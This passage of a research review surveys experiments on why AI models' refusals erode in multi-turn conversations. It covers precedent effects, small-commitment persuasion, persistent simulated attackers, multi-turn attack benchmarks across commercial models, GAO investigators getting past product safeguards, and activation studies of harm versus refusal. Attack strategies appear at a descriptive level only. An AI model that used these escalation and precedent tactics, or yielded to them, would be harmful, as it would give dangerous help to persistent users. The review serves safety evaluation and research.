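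Llama 2 is an old and fairly weak model, and those jailbreaks were not specifically multi-turn. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that some multi-turn attacks lose much of their advantage when all the attacks get the same limits on turns and retries.

A judge's mistakes also accumulate over tries. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, about 10% of goals will have a false success after ten replies each, and about 63% after a hundred. A fair baseline needs the same judge and the same number of judged replies as the attack.

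Resampling is a good explanation when an attacker gets more tries, but it can't explain why a model answers the same final request differently when only the earlier turns change and each condition gets one try. Most of the experiments below compare conditions in this second way.

### Length without escalation

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) padded tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks for agents with simulated tools, with up to 200,000 tokens. The padding was random tokens, fiction, encyclopedia articles or descriptions of other tasks. They used only tasks with hints and detailed instructions, which all the models could do without padding.

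With random padding, GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, went from refusing about 5% of the time to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell by at least half, from about 80%. GPT-5 kept refusing at a high rate throughout, and DeepSeek-V3.1 refused more often as the text approached its maximum input length. If longer text alone weakened refusals, all four models' refusal rates should have fallen.

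The drop for Grok 4 Fast also doesn't mean that it gave more harmful help. At 200,000 tokens its score on harmless tasks had fallen to zero, so it could no longer do the tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks halved, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of its extra refusals. Both models' performance declined less when the padding came before the task than after it.

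Jordan used a more natural comparison than random tokens, putting one harmless factual question before the request of interest. Nine models, all in commercial use in August 2026, answered that question and then received one of 60 requests for a negative opinion about some kind of institution. All nine complied less often than when they got the request on its own, by between 4 and 35 percentage points. An extra turn with a helpful answer clearly does not raise compliance by itself. But models sometimes decline these opinion questions, which are not requests for dangerous help, so the size of the drop may not carry over to such requests.

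### Earlier replies as precedent

In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's own words affect what it does later. They replayed finished conversations with the user's messages unchanged, replaced every assistant reply before the last with a neutral acknowledgement, and had the model write the final reply again. Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1.

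The neutral replies were also much shorter than the originals, so Li and colleagues used a subset of 264 conversations to compare short neutral replies with ones repeated to match the original length. The gains were 0.069 and 0.068, so the content of the old replies caused the difference, not their length. The tasks, such as coding and mathematics, didn't involve refusals, but the same method would work for them.

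In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model that refuses or answers one question does the same with the next. They gave three open models a series of questions from SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that test refusal. The models refused a question 90% of the time on average if they had refused the previous one, and 33% of the time if they had answered it.

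If only the latest turn matters, the difference between a conversation that starts with a refusal and one that starts with an answer shrinks by a constant factor at each turn:

$$\lambda = 0.90 + 0.67 - 1 = 0.57$$

where 0.67 is the chance that an answer follows an answer. The gap in refusal rates is 57 points one turn later, 32 points after two turns and about 6 after five. On these figures the first reply has a strong influence, but a fairly short one.

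However, Simhi and colleagues had arranged the questions so that neighbouring ones were similar. Even a model that ignored its history would refuse two clearly harmful questions in a row. Shuffling the questions weakened the carry-over, which either precedent or question similarity could explain. The transition rates therefore don't show how much of the effect comes from precedent.

In *Same Request, Different Boundary*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by keeping the final request the same. They sent eight models 50 real cybersecurity questions where it was unclear whether a model should help. Each question came either alone or after two fabricated exchanges in which the assistant had accepted or refused the same question. They later repeated the test with 20 requests, five models and three replies per condition.

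| Earlier exchanges | Full compliance, main test | Full compliance, repeat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.3% | 93.0% |
| Two refusals | 57.8% | 74.3% |
| Two acceptances | 81.0% | 90.0% |

Precedent made full compliance more likely in the main test. When acceptances replaced refusals, 106 replies changed to full compliance and only 13 changed the other way. Each reply was a single try, so resampling can't account for the difference.

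Length doesn't explain the gap either. Yang and colleagues tested 20 of the ambiguous requests after refusals and acceptances of matched length. Compliance was 42% after the refusals and 77% after the acceptances. When the assistant had instead accepted an unrelated request about resetting a password, compliance was 68%. Most of the gap therefore came from whether the assistant had been helping or refusing, and a smaller part from the subject of the earlier request.

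But earlier acceptances help an attacker only if they raise compliance above its level with no history, and the evidence for that is much weaker. Acceptances raised compliance by about 6 points in the main test but lowered it by 3 in the repeat. In another small panel, with ten requests and all eight models, they raised it by 6 to 10 points. By contrast, a refusal in the history reliably makes the model much more cautious. This caution seems selective, since the models still fully answered 397 of 400 clearly benign requests after two refusals.

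Even that effect depends on the model. In Jordan's experiment, the models themselves refused an exaggerated version of a request and then received the milder version. Claude Opus 5's compliance with the milder request rose from 29% when it got that request alone to 66% after the refusal, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 25% to 2%. When the models first refused an unrelated request, compliance rose on two Claude models and fell significantly on five of the nine models.

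On requests that models had refused on public safety benchmarks, no model complied significantly more after a refusal, and Opus 5 complied about 13 points less. Jordan suggests that a model tends to stick to the position it took when it first refused. A milder opinion may fall outside what the model refused, but a smaller piece of the same dangerous instructions does not.

There is less new evidence on long lists of examples. Nguyen and colleagues put 20 examples of harmful compliance before each of their 50 requests. The success rate rose from 24% to 44% on Vicuna, an older open model, and from 0% to 2% on Qwen3-8B. It stayed at 0% on Llama 2. They didn't try other numbers of examples or compare them with filler of equal length, so the test can't separate the effect of the examples from that of the extra text. The results suggest that a modest number of examples has little effect on some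 models.

### A small commitment before a larger request

Psychologists have long known that people who agree to a small request are more likely to agree to a larger one later. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) tested this and six other principles of persuasion on language models. In an earlier version, *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), the principles raised GPT-4o mini's compliance from about 33% to 72% across 28,000 conversations.

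The 2026 study used three newer models with reasoning switched on: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Every conversation ended with a request for help in making a regulated substance. Meincke and colleagues chose six substances that the models neither always refused nor always helped with. For each principle they wrote a prompt that used it and a control prompt that didn't, and ran 500 conversations for every combination:

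$$3\ \text{models}\times 6\ \text{substances}\times 7\ \text{principles}\times 2\ \text{prompts}\times 500 = 126{,}000$$

A language model rated each reply as no, partial or full compliance, and its ratings agreed reasonably well with those of two people. Averaged over all seven principles, compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%. It rose for all 21 pairings of a model and a principle, significantly in 19 of them. The models sometimes recognised the tactic in their written reasoning, but reasoning did not always prevent compliance.

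Prior commitment had the largest effect. Compliance rose from 47% to 83% when the conversation first included an easier, related request and an answer to it. The odds of compliance rose by a factor of about 5.5, slightly less than the smallest factor Pal measured for published jailbreak prompts.

The 36-point jump looks large partly because the starting point was near the middle of the scale. If the same factor applied to a request that a model answers 1% of the time, compliance would rise to only about 5%. It is unclear whether the factor would stay the same for such requests, because the study deliberately excluded substances that the models always refused.

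The commitment condition also combines several of these factors. In the example that Meincke and colleagues published, the control was the final request alone, and the other version added text, a related topic, an answer that set a precedent, and a step up in severity. Because the final request was the same in both, the comparison is strong evidence that this kind of history matters, but it does not show which part of the history was responsible.

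Jordan's results help a little, because both studies used the same version of GPT-5 mini. Jordan reports that, on that model, the commitment raised the share of replies that were not refusals from 33% to 66%, while Jordan's own harmless opening question lowered compliance from 46% to 12%. The numbers aren't directly comparable because the final requests were very different, but they make it unlikely that answering just any question would have produced the commitment effect. The earlier answer probably has to help with something close to what the model would refuse.

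### Rising severity

Rising severity, the factor that gives gradual escalation its name, is the hardest to test because each request in an escalating series differs from the one before.

Yang and colleagues came closest with a separate experiment on 75 cybersecurity requests, split equally among benign, ambiguous and high-risk. The user first asked for an explanation, then whether the task was feasible, then for a limited demonstration, and finally for another version. The researchers had fixed every turn before the final request in advance.

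Compliance fell from 74.2% when the models got the requests directly to 57.2% after the step-by-step conversation. For the high-risk requests, it fell from 51% to 32%. A smaller repeat found a larger overall drop of 39 points.

Some models seem to have detected the direction of the conversation. Among replies that changed from full compliance to refusal, 54% mentioned the earlier conversation, compared with 5% of those that stayed fully compliant. This evidence is only suggestive, because compliance with benign requests also fell, from 199 of 200 to 180 of 200.

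Two of the eight models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, complied more after the conversation, by 15 and 7 replies respectively. But the provider's separate safeguards had blocked 19 of the direct requests to Sol and 10 of those to Terra, and they blocked none after the conversation. The increases may therefore reflect the safeguards more than the models' own refusals.

This experiment doesn't isolate severity either. The last message asked for another version of something already in the conversation, whereas the direct condition contained the original request. Scripted conversations also leave out the ability to change course after seeing a reply, which is what makes a real attacker dangerous. The result still counts against the idea that breaking a harmful task into steps reliably weakens refusals.

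Earlier turns can also give the model facts that ought to change its answer. *DailySafe* (2026) tested this on several models, including some of the newest, with 60 pairs of everyday conversations. In one pair, a user wants to drive into a garage with 2.10 metres of clearance. Earlier in the conversation, the user gives the vehicle's height as 2.26 metres in one version and 2.00 metres in the other. The final request, the images and the assistant's earlier replies were identical within each pair. Claude Opus 5.5 went along with the plan in 3% of trials when the danger was present and 73% when it was not. For GPT-6 Sol, the figures were 17% and 85%.

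Across the four models tested, the shift was between 64 and 72 points. It was nearly as large in the pairs where the earlier replies were only neutral acknowledgements, so the models were responding to what the user had told them. In the same way, an escalating conversation can make a model more cautious by revealing a harmful purpose that no single message makes clear. Whether the model then refuses more or less often depends on whether the precedent set by its earlier replies influences it more than what it has learned about the user's aim.

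### Which ingredients experiments have isolated

Researchers have best isolated the effects of repeated attempts and precedent. Resending an unchanged request produces many successes on weak models, and placing fabricated refusals or acceptances before an identical request changes the answer in a single try. Padding experiments have isolated the effect of length, but its direction varies between models.

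The evidence does not isolate the effect of rising severity. The Wharton experiments combine it with precedent and extra text, and *The Slow Drift of Support* combines it with the number of turns. The many-example finding shows that filling the context with examples of compliance can make models comply with harmful requests more often, but the newer test with 20 examples did not control for prompt length.

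A direct test of gradual escalation would compare a series of escalating requests with an equally long series of mild ones, both ending in the same harmful request. It would keep reply length and the number of tries the same for both series, and include requests that the model nearly always refuses.

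## How often refusals survive a long conversation

Researchers can measure how often refusals give way over a conversation without knowing which factor is responsible. The failure rates published in 2026 range from under 8% to over 96%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what each study counted and who played the user.

### Fifty-one replies to a persistent user

In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested three open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, in unusually long conversations. The models were OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Google's Gemma-4-26B. Each received two harmful opening requests, one for medical advice that should come from a professional and one for information about building weapons. A second copy of the same model played the user and was told to keep pursuing the original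 aim. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, labelled every reply safe or unsafe.

Salmani and Lewis measure conversation length by depth, which counts messages from both sides. The opening request is depth 0, the model replies at odd depths, and the simulated user writes at even ones, so depth 11 is the model's sixth reply and depth 101 is its 51st.

For the short conversations, they explored every branch of a tree. The model wrote two replies to the opening request, the simulated user wrote two follow-ups to each of them, and so on down to depth 11, where a tree has $2^{11}=2{,}048$ replies. They built ten trees for each model and request. A full tree of depth 101 would be too large to generate, so for the long conversations they followed single paths, 2,500 for each model and request.

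| Model | Request | Safe at first reply | Safe at sixth reply | Safe at 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

On average, the safe share fell by 47 percentage points between the first reply and the sixth, or about nine points per reply. It fell by another 19 points over the next 45 replies, or less than half a point per reply. A test of six replies would therefore have caught most of the decline.

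Resampling doesn't explain this decline. These figures are shares of the replies at a given depth, and extra attempts alone wouldn't change them, so something in the context must have changed the odds of a refusal.

Salmani and Lewis ran the same classifier on the simulated user's messages to check whether the user had simply become better at asking. Early in the conversations, the classifier marked many of these messages unsafe. After depths of 30 to 40, it marked about half or more of them safe for much of the remaining conversation, yet the model's replies kept getting less safe. If each reply depended only on the message just before it, milder messages should have brought safer replies. Salmani and Lewis infer that the earlier conversation, including the model's own concessions, affects its replies. This fits the evidence on precedent, although they did not replace the earlier replies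 to see what would change.

Salmani and Lewis also point out a weakness in the inference. A message can look harmless to a classifier when it only refers back to harmful content earlier in the conversation, even though the user may be asking for just as much as before in fewer words. The classifier might also judge a reply more harshly because of the conversation around it, which would make safety appear to fall faster than it does. Salmani and Lewis used one judge throughout and leave other classifiers and human raters to later work.

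Because the same model plays both sides, no model faces an attacker more capable than itself. But each model faces a different attacker, so the table can't be used to rank them, and Salmani and Lewis don't try to. Safety training may also make a model attack less forcefully, in which case a human or a specialised attacking model could do more damage.

Each starting rate is based on only 20 replies, two from each of ten trees, so Gemma's 85% means 17 out of 20. The 2,048 replies at the bottom of a tree all descend from the same two first replies, so they provide much less information than 2,048 separate conversations would. The declines are still too large and too consistent to be explained by these limitations. But the study tested only two requests, so it shows that such a decline can happen and gives little evidence of how common it is.

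### What follows a safe first answer

Salmani and Lewis let conversations continue after an unsafe reply, so their figures for later turns combine models that were still refusing with models that had stopped refusing long before. The *post-refusal failure rate* separates the two by measuring what share of the conversations that begin with a safe reply later turn unsafe.

Jamil and Schmitt (2026), in *TAF-MED*, measured this rate with 500 invented medical scenarios, which two physicians reviewed. In each scenario, the user describes a serious condition, announces a plan to treat it without a doctor and asks for guidance on medication. The user then asks for the same guidance in other ways in two follow-up messages. The researchers fixed all three messages in advance, so every model received the same ones, although each conversation also included the model's own earlier replies. They ran all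 the scenarios on eight models, which produced 4,000 conversations and 12,000 replies.

GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, judged the replies. It marked a reply unsafe if it helped the user carry out the plan, for instance by confirming a drug or a dose, even if the reply also contained a warning. It gave a middle label to replies that disclosed relevant information but nothing the user could act on.

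Across all models, 26.4% of first replies were unsafe, followed by 63.0% of second replies and 53.1% of third replies. Of the 4,000 conversations, 2,915 began with a safe reply, and 1,789 of those later turned unsafe:

$$F=\frac{\text{safe at turn 1, then unsafe at turn 2 or 3}}{\text{safe at turn 1}}=\frac{1{,}789}{2{,}915}\approx 61.4\%$$

Most of these failures came at once. The first follow-up produced 1,565 of them, or 53.7% of the conversations that had begun safely. That left 1,350, and the second follow-up produced a failure in 224 of those, or 16.6%. The share that survived both is the product of the two survival rates:

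$$(1-0.537)\times(1-0.166)\approx 0.386$$

About 39% of refusals survived two follow-ups (100% minus the 61.4% above). If each follow-up had defeated 53.7% of the remaining refusals, only 21% would have survived both.

The first follow-up removed the cases where the model was easiest to persuade, and the refusals that remained were probably stronger from the start. The drop from 53.7% to 16.6% therefore doesn't mean that refusals grow stronger as a conversation continues. This selection also makes it risky to predict the results of a tenth turn from those of a third.

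Of the 2,521 conversations with an unsafe second reply, 495 had a safe third reply, but by then the user already had the information. Counting only the last reply would give a failure rate of 53.1%, but 71.6% of all conversations contained at least one unsafe reply.

| Model | Unsafe first reply | Post-refusal failure rate | Any unsafe reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 14.8% | 24.4% | 35.6% |
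| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.2% | 38.8% | 49.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.0% | 48.5% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.4% | 67.4% | 74.2% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 24.8% | 81.9% | 86.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.8% | 96.2% | 97.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 33.8% | 70.9% | 80.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 55.0% | 79.5% | 90.6% |

The first six models would look fairly similar in a single-turn test, with unsafe rates between 14.8% and 25.8%, but their post-refusal failure rates range from 24.4% to 96.2%. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 have initial unsafe rates within half a point of each other, but their post-refusal failure rates are 19 points apart. Gemini 2.5 Pro has a lower initial unsafe rate than GPT-5.4 Mini, but after refusing, it later fails in nearly every conversation.

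First-turn results give a mostly correct ranking of the models but a badly wrong estimate of how much they differ. The two rankings have a correlation of 0.81, and only four of the 28 pairs of models change places.

The post-refusal failure rate can mislead too, because it ignores conversations that fail immediately. Llama 4 Maverick's rate covers only the 219 scenarios in which it began safely, compared with 418 for Grok 4.3. Its 79.5% looks slightly better than DeepSeek's 81.9%, but only because so many of its failures came earlier. If $u$ is the share of unsafe first replies, the share of conversations with any unsafe reply is approximately

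$$u+(1-u)F$$

This formula gives $0.55+0.45\times0.795\approx 91\%$ for Llama 4 Maverick and $0.248+0.752\times0.819\approx 86\%$ for DeepSeek. DeepSeek does better on this fuller measure. The formula is approximate because a few conversations began with the middle label.

Two physicians labelled 400 of the conversations without knowing which model had written them, and the judge agreed with their final labels on 94.3% of replies. Because the judge missed some failures, the overall post-refusal failure rate of 61.4% is probably a little low. On those 400 conversations, the rate was 54.7% by the judge's labels and 60.1% by the physicians'.

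The failures are harder to interpret. Among the conversations that began safely, the share that failed at the first follow-up ranged from 21.5% to 79.9%, depending on which of seven ways the user recast the request. It was lowest when the user asked about getting hold of the medicine. Many of the other follow-ups would be acceptable questions from someone with no plan to self-treat, so the models may have judged the latest message with too little regard for what the user had said before. Jamil and Schmitt consider this explanation consistent with their results but did not test it.

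On that reading, some of these failures occur because the model doesn't recognise that the refusal should still apply, and they involve little competition between objectives. Jordan found that models tend to stick to the position they first took. This suggests why an earlier refusal might not help, since a recast question can fall outside that position.

In all 500 scenarios, the user announces a plan before sending the follow-ups, so the benchmark can't show whether a model refuses because of the plan announced earlier or because it avoids all discussion of medicines. Sending the same follow-ups without the plan would help to distinguish the two. *DailySafe*, which has matched pairs of safe and dangerous conversations, could make that distinction in everyday situations.

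The percentages also depend on the settings. Jamil and Schmitt used no system prompt, minimized randomness and turned reasoning off where they could. When they repeated an earlier run under these more uniform settings, several models' rates changed, especially that of Grok 4.3, the best performer, but every model still did worse on the second reply than on the first.

### Fifteen commercial models under adaptive attack

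A real attacker can change approach after each reply. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) tested 15 commercial models against attackers who could do this. Both authors work for Cisco, which sells AI security products. Each model received the same 2,006 single prompts, and the 15 together faced 6,986 multi-turn attacks.

Attack success rates ranged from 2.2% to 64.9% on the single prompts and from 7.9% to 88.3% in the multi-turn attacks. The last column below shows how the odds of success changed between the two tests.

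| Model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks | Odds multiplied by about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% | 12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% | 2.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% | 15 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% | 0.2 |

The odds rose by about the same factor for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4, so Gemini's larger rise in percentage points (55 versus 22) doesn't show that it is far more sensitive to conversation. Gemini's rate ended so much higher mainly because it started higher.

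Nova 2 Lite, an Amazon model, and the other two Nova models in the test showed the opposite pattern, resisting attacks better in conversations than in single prompts. This may be because Cisco's team filled part of the single-prompt set with prompts that often succeed, many of which use known jailbreak techniques. A model can be weak against those and still resist a persistent attacker. The two tests also contain different numbers and kinds of attempts, so the difference between their results doesn't measure the effect of adding turns to the same request. Conley and Chang describe their design as comparative rather than causal. Their results support their main point, that a single-prompt score is a poor guide to how a model fares in conversation.

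Conley and Chang ran the same tests on Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode on and off, which makes for a cleaner comparison. Turning reasoning on cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks from 88.3% to 43.5%, and of single-prompt attacks from 34.2% to 24.0%. A result from one model doesn't establish that reasoning helps generally, and Meincke and colleagues found that models with reasoning on still yielded to persuasion. But a customer who turned reasoning off for speed would have had no reason to expect attacks to succeed so much more often.

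Gradual escalation was the least successful of the five attack strategies compared, at 20.0% across all models, and role-play was the most successful, at 29.9%. Within each strategy, the most and least vulnerable models were about 80 to 89 percentage points apart, so the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of strategy. The low rate for escalation agrees with Yang and colleagues' finding that stepwise conversations often made models more cautious.

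Several features of the test limit what can be concluded from its exact figures. Some of its categories, such as profanity and getting a model to reveal its system prompt, involve no dangerous help, so a success does not always mean harmful compliance. Conley and Chang took the success labels from Cisco's existing test pipeline and did not recheck them. They also ran the models without the filters and instructions that a finished product would add.

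The number of attacks also overstates the effective sample size. Each of the 15 models faced about 466 multi-turn attacks, but these came from only about 97 conversations per model, or 1,456 in total. If the attacks were independent, the margin of error on Claude Opus 4.5's 11.2% rate would be about 3 percentage points either way. If attacks within a conversation tend to succeed or fail together, it could be as much as 6 points. Eight of the models have multi-turn rates between 7.9% and 16.2%, and their order within that range is uncertain.

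In an earlier Cisco study of open-weight models, multi-turn attacks succeeded 25.9% to 92.8% of the time, according to Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco*. Success rates against the worst commercial models fall well inside that range, so keeping a model's weights private evidently does not make its refusals last.

### Covert tests of finished products

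People mostly use these models through products that add filters and monitoring and can suspend accounts. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports covert tests of four such products by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress. In spring 2026, GAO investigators randomly assigned Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini to one of two scenarios in which a user wants to plan a physical attack.

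The investigators' prompts triggered safeguards on all four platforms, which refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts. The investigators got around these safeguards with commonly known techniques, and each platform produced usable information in under 12 hours. GAO checked the information through its own research and with outside experts. GAO notes that none of it was new, but that the platforms assembled it in hours rather than weeks or months.

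The four companies replied that they test their systems continually and use several layers of protection, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). All four told GAO they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of information technology and cybersecurity, acknowledged those assurances but said the current technology could be dangerous.

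GAO ran its experiment once on each platform and did not disclose which platform produced which result, so its tests can't be used to estimate a failure rate or rank the platforms. They also don't show how much the length of the conversations mattered, because 12 hours is enough time for many fresh attempts. The tests do show that a refusal, or even losing an account, did not stop a determined user on any of the four platforms.

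The products had changed by the time GAO released the report in November 2026. By then, FAR.AI had tried and failed to jailbreak Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But it tested only the chemical, biological and cyber domains, where developers concentrate their strongest defences, so GAO's scenarios might still succeed.

### OpenAI's account of long conversations

The users in all these tests were trying to get round a refusal, but OpenAI raised the problem of long conversations in a different setting, after reports of people using ChatGPT during acute mental-health crises. OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer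 that goes against its safeguards.

OpenAI gave no failure rate, so the statement can't be compared with the experiments. It matters because it comes from the company's experience with its own users, and because a refusal that weakens over weeks of conversation can harm those users even if they aren't trying to get around it.

The company's first responses targeted the model. A week later, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models. Cisco's result for Grok suggests that this could help, though Grok is another company's model. In October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that an update to ChatGPT's default model, made with the help of more than 170 mental-health experts, had cut undesirable responses by 65% to 80%. According to The Decoder's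 *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, OpenAI also said the updated model was over 95% reliable in longer, more difficult conversations.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) explains that the company trained ChatGPT to take account of earlier warning signs when a later request looks ordinary. The company also introduced *safety summaries*, short factual notes that a separate model writes about worrying parts of earlier conversations. ChatGPT can consult these notes in new conversations for a limited time, and only when they bear on a serious risk.

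For long single conversations, OpenAI reports a 50% gain in safe responses when the risk was suicide or self-harm, and a 16% gain when the user might hurt someone else. When the warning signs came from a separate conversation, the gains on GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, were 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others. Users showed no meaningful preference between everyday replies with and without the summaries.

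OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, but the gains put a ceiling on them. A share can't exceed 100%, so if safe responses rose by half, the earlier version gave them at most two-thirds of the time:

$$s\times1.5\le 1\quad\Rightarrow\quad s\le 0.67$$

If OpenAI meant 50 percentage points, the earlier share was at most 50%. Both upper limits are far below the 95% OpenAI had reported seven months earlier. The model versions may have differed, but the gap is probably because OpenAI designed the new tests around especially hard cases, in which the risk became clear only gradually. A reliability figure for "long conversations" is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the conversations tested.

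OpenAI says its safety report for GPT-5.6 includes mental-health tests in which a simulated user pushes back against the model. It also reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol in severe cases where the harm emerges from context rather than from an explicit request. These are OpenAI's own evaluations, and outside researchers have not yet repeated Salmani and Lewis's 51-reply conversations on models of this generation.

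### Which models and subjects hold up best

Only four models appear in both *TAF-MED* and Cisco's test.

| Model | Post-refusal failure rate, medical | Multi-turn attack success, Cisco |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.8% | 13.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.5% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.4% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 70.9% | 12.2% |

The first three come in the same order in both, but GPT-5.4 Mini moves from last place to first. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), which tests the security of agents rather than refusals, also found Claude Opus 4.6 (7.9%) and GPT-5.4 (9.5%) less vulnerable than Gemini 2.5 Pro (16.8%). The difference between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 was not significant. The Claude models did comparatively well in each of these tests and the Gemini models comparatively badly.

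Models from the same brand can rank very differently. Grok 4.3 had the lowest failure rate of the eight models in the medical conversations, while Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off had the highest of the 15 in Cisco's test. The two tests used different versions of Grok and different users, and either could explain the difference in rank. All of these models also have successors, so the rankings describe products that many people no longer use.

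The rates can't be compared across studies because each uses a different denominator. Salmani and Lewis report shares of replies at one depth, and Cisco reports shares of attacks. *TAF-MED* alone could report 26%, 53%, 61% or 72% from the same 12,000 replies, depending on whether it counts first replies, last replies, conversations that began safely or all conversations.

The type of user differs just as much. Jamil and Schmitt's user follows a script, Cisco's attackers adapt to each reply, and Salmani and Lewis's simulated user is only as capable as the model it faces. None of the three included equally long conversations with a user who had no harmful aim until the final message. Their results therefore describe what happens when a user persists in a harmful aim, and they don't show whether a refusal would also weaken after fifty harmless exchanges.

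Refusals seem to give way most easily on medical advice. In Salmani and Lewis's experiment, all three models were less safe on the medical request than on the weapons request, at both the sixth reply and the 51st. In Cisco's single-prompt tests, specialised advice was among the three types of content with the highest attack success rates. One likely reason is that harmful medical requests are harder to tell from legitimate ones. A carer and a poisoner can ask the same question about medicines, whereas few people have a good reason to ask how to build a weapon.

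Strict judging may account for some of the difference. A classifier that marks any specific dosing advice as unsafe will find more failures in a medical conversation, including replies that a pharmacist would consider sensible. This does not explain the weapons results, where the three open models still gave unsafe answers in 56% to 64% of their 51st replies.

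## Recognising harm and refusing as separate steps inside the model

When a model refuses a dangerous request but answers a reworded version, it may have failed to detect the harm in the new wording, or it may have detected the harm and helped anyway. The replies look the same in both cases, so researchers have looked for the difference inside the model.

The competing-objectives account predicts that the model recognises the harm but other pressures outweigh it. If the model never recognises the harm, mismatched generalisation is the better explanation.

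### Reading and changing activations

As a model processes text, each layer computes a list of numbers for every token, called the token's *activations*. In Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, each list has 4,096 numbers, which define a point in 4,096-dimensional space. If harmful and harmless requests fall in different regions of that space, subtracting the average harmless point from the average harmful one gives a *direction*, an arrow from the harmless region to the harmful one.

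A linear probe takes a weighted sum of a model's activations and compares it with a threshold. If a probe can sort new requests into harmful and harmless, the activations contain that information, but the model might not use it.

To test whether particular activations influence refusal, researchers change them while the model is running and check whether the reply changes. *Steering* adds a direction to the activations. *Activation patching* runs the model on two prompts and copies selected activations from one run into the other. If a model answers a harmful request wrapped in a jailbreak, but refuses it after receiving activations from the same request without the jailbreak, those activations influence refusal.

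Saying that a model "recognises" harm therefore means only that its activations differ reliably between harmful and harmless requests.

### From one direction to two

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reported that one direction governs refusal in each of a wide range of open chat models. Changing the activations along it made the models refuse more or less often. The paper did not establish what the direction represents, and suggested it might be "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) found that activations line up less with this direction when the model reads a jailbreak prompt.

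In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated harmfulness from refusal by comparing the last token of the user's request with the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn. They used plain requests, including harmful ones that the models answered and harmless ones that the models refused.

The model's activations at the end of a harmful request were similar whether it went on to answer or refuse. A few tokens later, at the end of the prompt, the activations for harmful requests it answered were close to those for harmless requests it answered. So the activations reflected whether the request was harmful at the end of the request, and whether the model would answer or refuse at the end of the prompt.

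Steering along either direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone couldn't show what each direction represented. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Steering a harmless request along the harm direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering it along the refusal direction mostly left the answer at "No".

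The second result is weaker than it looks because "No" is also a natural way to begin a refusal. The refusal direction might push the model towards that word regardless of what the model recognises about harm. A reader of a LessWrong post about the work asked what counted as refusal in this test. The team replied that the direction may mostly produce refusal words, and that it is an open question whether models represent declining as a broader concept. Steering along the harm direction moved the answer away from "No", so this problem doesn't affect the evidence that the harm direction is separate.

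Jailbreak prompts lowered the refusal signal overall, but the harm signal stayed high for some kinds of jailbreak. Zhao and colleagues used the harm signal to build a detector that correctly classified 75% of persuasion-based jailbreaks on Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. The harm signal also changed little when they fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests, which suggests that training can alter refusal while leaving recognition of harm mostly intact.

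Other jailbreaks do seem to make the model recognise harm less. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) found that successful jailbreaks lowered the harm signal at the end of the instruction in most of the models it tested, but the kinds that lowered it most were not the most successful. The paper checked its harm direction by showing that adding it caused refusals, but Zhao and colleagues' results show that a refusal direction would pass the same check.

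*HARC* (2026) found three different patterns in one model:

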